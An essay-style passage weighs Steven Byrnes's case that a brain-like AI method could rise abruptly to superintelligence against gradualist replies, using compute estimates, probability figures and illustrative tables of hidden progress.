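Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that the next important method will be more like the brain than like a language model. He cites the human brain as evidence that such a method exists. The brain's design has to fit in a fairly small genome and has barely changed since people lived on the African savannah. Yet people with that design invented farming, science and computers without first being given examples of them.

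The brain proves that a powerful learning method is possible, but not that researchers will find it soon or that their first version will work well. Evolution had a long time to tune the brain, and an early imitation might lack much of that tuning. Byrnes thinks developers could close such gaps quickly by drawing on about 100,000 papers on how the brain works.

Byrnes also argues that the LSTM and the transformer improve at different rates as compute grows, so there is no reason to expect a brain-like method to improve at the same rate as language models. He guesses that such a method could reach human level with a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022, perhaps on a single gaming graphics card.

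If a large model in 2022 took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, ten times as much as GPT-3, a thousandth of that is 3 × 10^21 FLOP. GPT-4o's estimated training compute is more than 10,000 times larger, so if Byrnes is right, any major laboratory could train the new system many times over. But he bases his guess on his theories of what the brain computes, and nobody has built a system that could test it.

### Progress hidden below the record

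Byrnes expects little warning because a brain-like system would not begin by imitating people. Language models became useful quickly by learning from human text. A brain-like system would have to develop its abilities from scratch, and few people would pay attention until it could do something language models couldn't.

A record of the best scores can leave out this kind of progress completely. In the invented example below, the old method gains five points a year and the new one doubles its score every year.

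| Year | Old method | New method | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 105 | 20 | 105 |
| 2 | 110 | 40 | 110 |
| 3 | 115 | 80 | 115 |
| 4 | 120 | 160 | 160 |

The record rises by 45 points in year 4. That is nine years of progress at the old rate in a single year, so the record jumps eight years ahead of the old trend, even though each method stayed on its own trend. Aeroplanes crossed the Atlantic after a similar period of hidden improvement. Someone who tracked the new method's scores would have had three years' warning, if the same test could measure both methods.

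Byrnes doubts that it could. In 2026 he compared language models to aeroplanes and the next method to a rocket. A better heat tile helps a rocket but not an aeroplane, and people who judge new ideas by whether they improve language models may likewise dismiss the important ones.

### From unimpressive to superhuman in 30 person-years

Byrnes estimates that, once a brain-like system does anything impressive, turning it into a superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. A superintelligence here is a system that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects this step to take at most two years and thinks a single training run might be enough. The scenario *AI 2027*, which assumes that language models lead to superintelligence, implies millions of person-years of research for the same step, much of it done by AI systems.

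Byrnes compares the step to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to bring to the level of a skilled person but little further work to make far better. AlphaGo allows a rough estimate of that further work. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, and the much stronger AlphaGo Master appeared 14 and a half months after AlphaGo beat the European champion. If the team stayed the same size, that was about 18 to 24 person-years, which is within Byrnes's range. But Go suits self-play unusually well, and DeepMind's StarCraft program was far weaker without human games.

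Gradualists object that computers' advantages in speed, memory and copying would appear before a system reached human level, not only afterwards. A poor reasoner that runs very fast might already be useful, which would spread the change over a longer period. Byrnes answers that progress would be slow only if some obstacle let a system do impressive work but took hundreds of person-years to remove, and he can't think of one. Memory might be such an obstacle, since the first systems that learn continuously may do so badly and improve gradually.

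Byrnes's scenario also depends on the new method starting from scratch. AlphaProof and today's reasoning models began with human examples and then learned from experience. If the next method does the same, it will begin near the current record, and much less of its progress will be hidden.

Byrnes concedes that technologies with extreme profit potential rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. He offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. He also points out that a simple idea can take a long time to find even when many people are looking for it, as with some mathematical proofs.

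By February 2026 he had stopped saying that language models would plateau, because they might keep improving in some ways while remaining weak in others. He admitted that their recent abilities would probably have surprised him. He still forecast that the next method would go from obscurity to superintelligence within a year or two, even without self-improving AI speeding up the research.

In July 2026 Byrnes added a reply to those who expect a long series of small improvements because language models had one. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he argues that the usual account of that series is misleading. To the extent that it is right, he thinks the improvements came from language models' heavy use of data and compute, and that a brain-like method would not use them so heavily.

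### Odds from a sceptical reply

Another AI safety researcher, replying to Byrnes, estimated about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 advanced AI chips will take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before a larger group builds powerful AI. The researcher considered a smaller jump more likely, one worth at least two years of overall AI progress, or perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute. The estimated chance of such a jump is about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% over the whole period before AI becomes far superhuman.

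About half of the 20% therefore falls in the period after AI research is automated. The estimates also include the chance that no new method arrives in time, so they can't be compared directly with the 33–50% base rate for successful switches. If 40% of switches brought such a jump, a 10% chance overall would imply a 25% chance of a switch before automation. But the base rate counts jumps on single benchmarks, and being two years ahead across all of AI is harder than making a jump on one benchmark.

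The reply gives several reasons to expect gradual progress:

- Language models are some evidence of how quickly future methods will improve, even if the methods are different.
- Developers will probably first achieve important results with a lot of compute and only later learn to achieve them cheaply.
- Inventors usually produce a poor version of a technology before a good one.
- Companies have already invested heavily in AI, as gradualists predicted.

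The researcher thinks the last point should roughly halve the odds of a sudden breakthrough by a small team. Someone who was 50% confident in such a breakthrough would drop to 33%, and someone who was 90% confident would drop only to 82%.

However, according to the reply, a jump becomes more plausible as available compute grows, as more people do research, and as AI systems take over some of that research. The reply also discusses the possibility that gains from compute become steeper. Each tenfold increase in effective compute may now improve a language model by about one standard deviation of human performance, and this could rise to between four and six standard deviations around human level.

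Going from an average person's performance to that of roughly the best person in 30,000 is a rise of four standard deviations. At the present rate of one standard deviation per tenfold increase in effective compute, that takes a 10,000-fold increase, or about three years if effective compute grows 20-fold a year. At four standard deviations per tenfold increase, it would take about nine months.

The researcher doesn't rule out a new method. If AGI arrives before 2035, the researcher thinks there is about a 65% chance that language models, including those trained further by reinforcement learning, will be the main route to it. The researcher could imagine changing that estimate to anything from 30% to 90%, so the smaller percentages are also very uncertain.

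### Would a new method resume at the old rate?

Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, expects a new method to have less effect on the trend. In 2026 he argued that leading laboratories won't risk a new approach while larger language models keep improving. If progress stalls, he expects them to spend a few months testing ideas researchers have already proposed, and to find one that lets scaling continue. He thinks progress will then most likely resume where language models left off and at the same rate.

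Speech recognition may have followed this pattern, since deep networks brought the error rate to about where the earlier trend would have put it. But translation systems based on recurrent networks were still improving quickly when the transformer replaced them. The pace also increased after AlexNet and, in Epoch AI's data, with reasoning models. The history is therefore better evidence that new methods keep progress going than that they keep it at the same rate.

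Alexander also argues that the next method will have its full effect sooner. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and he attributes most of that time to scaling up. If someone invents a new method in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could immediately use it to train a very large model.

He uses this to argue that a new method would not delay AI by much, but it is also a reason to expect a jump. Suppose a new method is three times as efficient as the old one at 10^20 FLOP, and that each hundredfold increase in compute triples its advantage:

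| Training compute (FLOP) | Compute-equivalent gain | Progress at 20-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 3 | 4 months |
| 10^22 | 9 | 9 months |
| 10^24 | 27 | 13 months |
| 10^26 | 81 | 18 months |

If developers had only 10^20 FLOP and their budgets grew fivefold a year, they would need more than eight years to reach the last row, and the growing advantage would look like a steeper slope. If they already had 10^26 FLOP, they could get the whole gain in the first large run. In this example the jump is about a year and a half, still less than two years.

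Some gradualists accept that a bigger mismatch would produce an abrupt change. In their example, a field's standard methods stop improving at around 10^25 FLOP, researchers have 10^30 FLOP available, and a new method is more than ten times as efficient. They don't think the transformer was a case like this, and they expect such mismatches to become rarer as a field grows.

Existing compute also doesn't shorten experiments in the physical world. So a jump is more plausible in proofs, programs and simulated games, where a computer can quickly generate and check the experience a system learns from.

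### More researchers and AI assistance

Alexander thinks that as the easy ideas run out, the growing number of researchers will keep the time between major advances roughly constant, and that AI assistance may shorten it. Christiano's argument implies that more researchers should also make each new method's first gains smaller, because someone is likely to try a weak version early. There could then be more switches but fewer large jumps.

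AI assistance with research also complicates measuring jumps in years of progress. A 400-fold gain equals two years of progress at recent rates. If AI systems doubled that pace, the same gain would equal only one year. It would count as a smaller jump, even though the systems had improved by just as much and regulators and safety testers had no more time to respond.

Christiano expected AI to speed up research gradually, with the time needed to double its speed falling from a year to six months and then to three. Byrnes expects language models to remain useful research tools, comparable to programming libraries and search engines. If Byrnes is right, AI assistance before the switch will do little to make the switch's effects more gradual.

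### Has reinforcement learning already used up part of the gain?

Reasoning models already learn partly from their own attempts, so some of the benefit of this kind of training may have arrived with them, as a small jump in performance and faster progress afterward. If the next switch is further reinforcement learning on language models, the easiest gains may already have been made, and the rest may come as developers add tasks and compute.

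Byrnes thinks that very little of the gain has arrived so far. In 2026 he cited experiments in which the same model, before reinforcement learning, could usually find the same correct answers given about a thousand attempts. Picking one answer out of a thousand takes about ten yes-or-no choices (2^10 is 1,024), so he credits reinforcement learning with about ten bits of improvement, compared with hundreds or thousands from imitating text. He cautioned that laboratories may have better unpublished methods. Finding an answer on the first attempt instead of the thousandth is still a large practical gain, especially when nobody can check all thousand.

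The disagreement is partly about what would count as a switch. Byrnes has in mind a system that keeps changing its weights as it learns and builds on what it has already discovered. Today's reasoning models are a poor precedent for such a system because their weights normally stay fixed while people use them.

But developers might reach such a system gradually. For example, a million copies of a model could each gather a week of experience, and the developers could use the best results to train the next model. Byrnes expects this to fail eventually because the model would also learn from its own mistakes, become more confident in them and make worse ones. A model learns nothing new from training on its own unfiltered output, since it already predicts that output as well as possible.

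The method needs some way to separate good results from bad ones. AlphaProof used a program that checks proofs, and other systems could use experiments or human review. Where such checks are easy to run, each generation of models could learn more from experience than the one before. The switch would then be gradual, with no single date at which to look for a jump.
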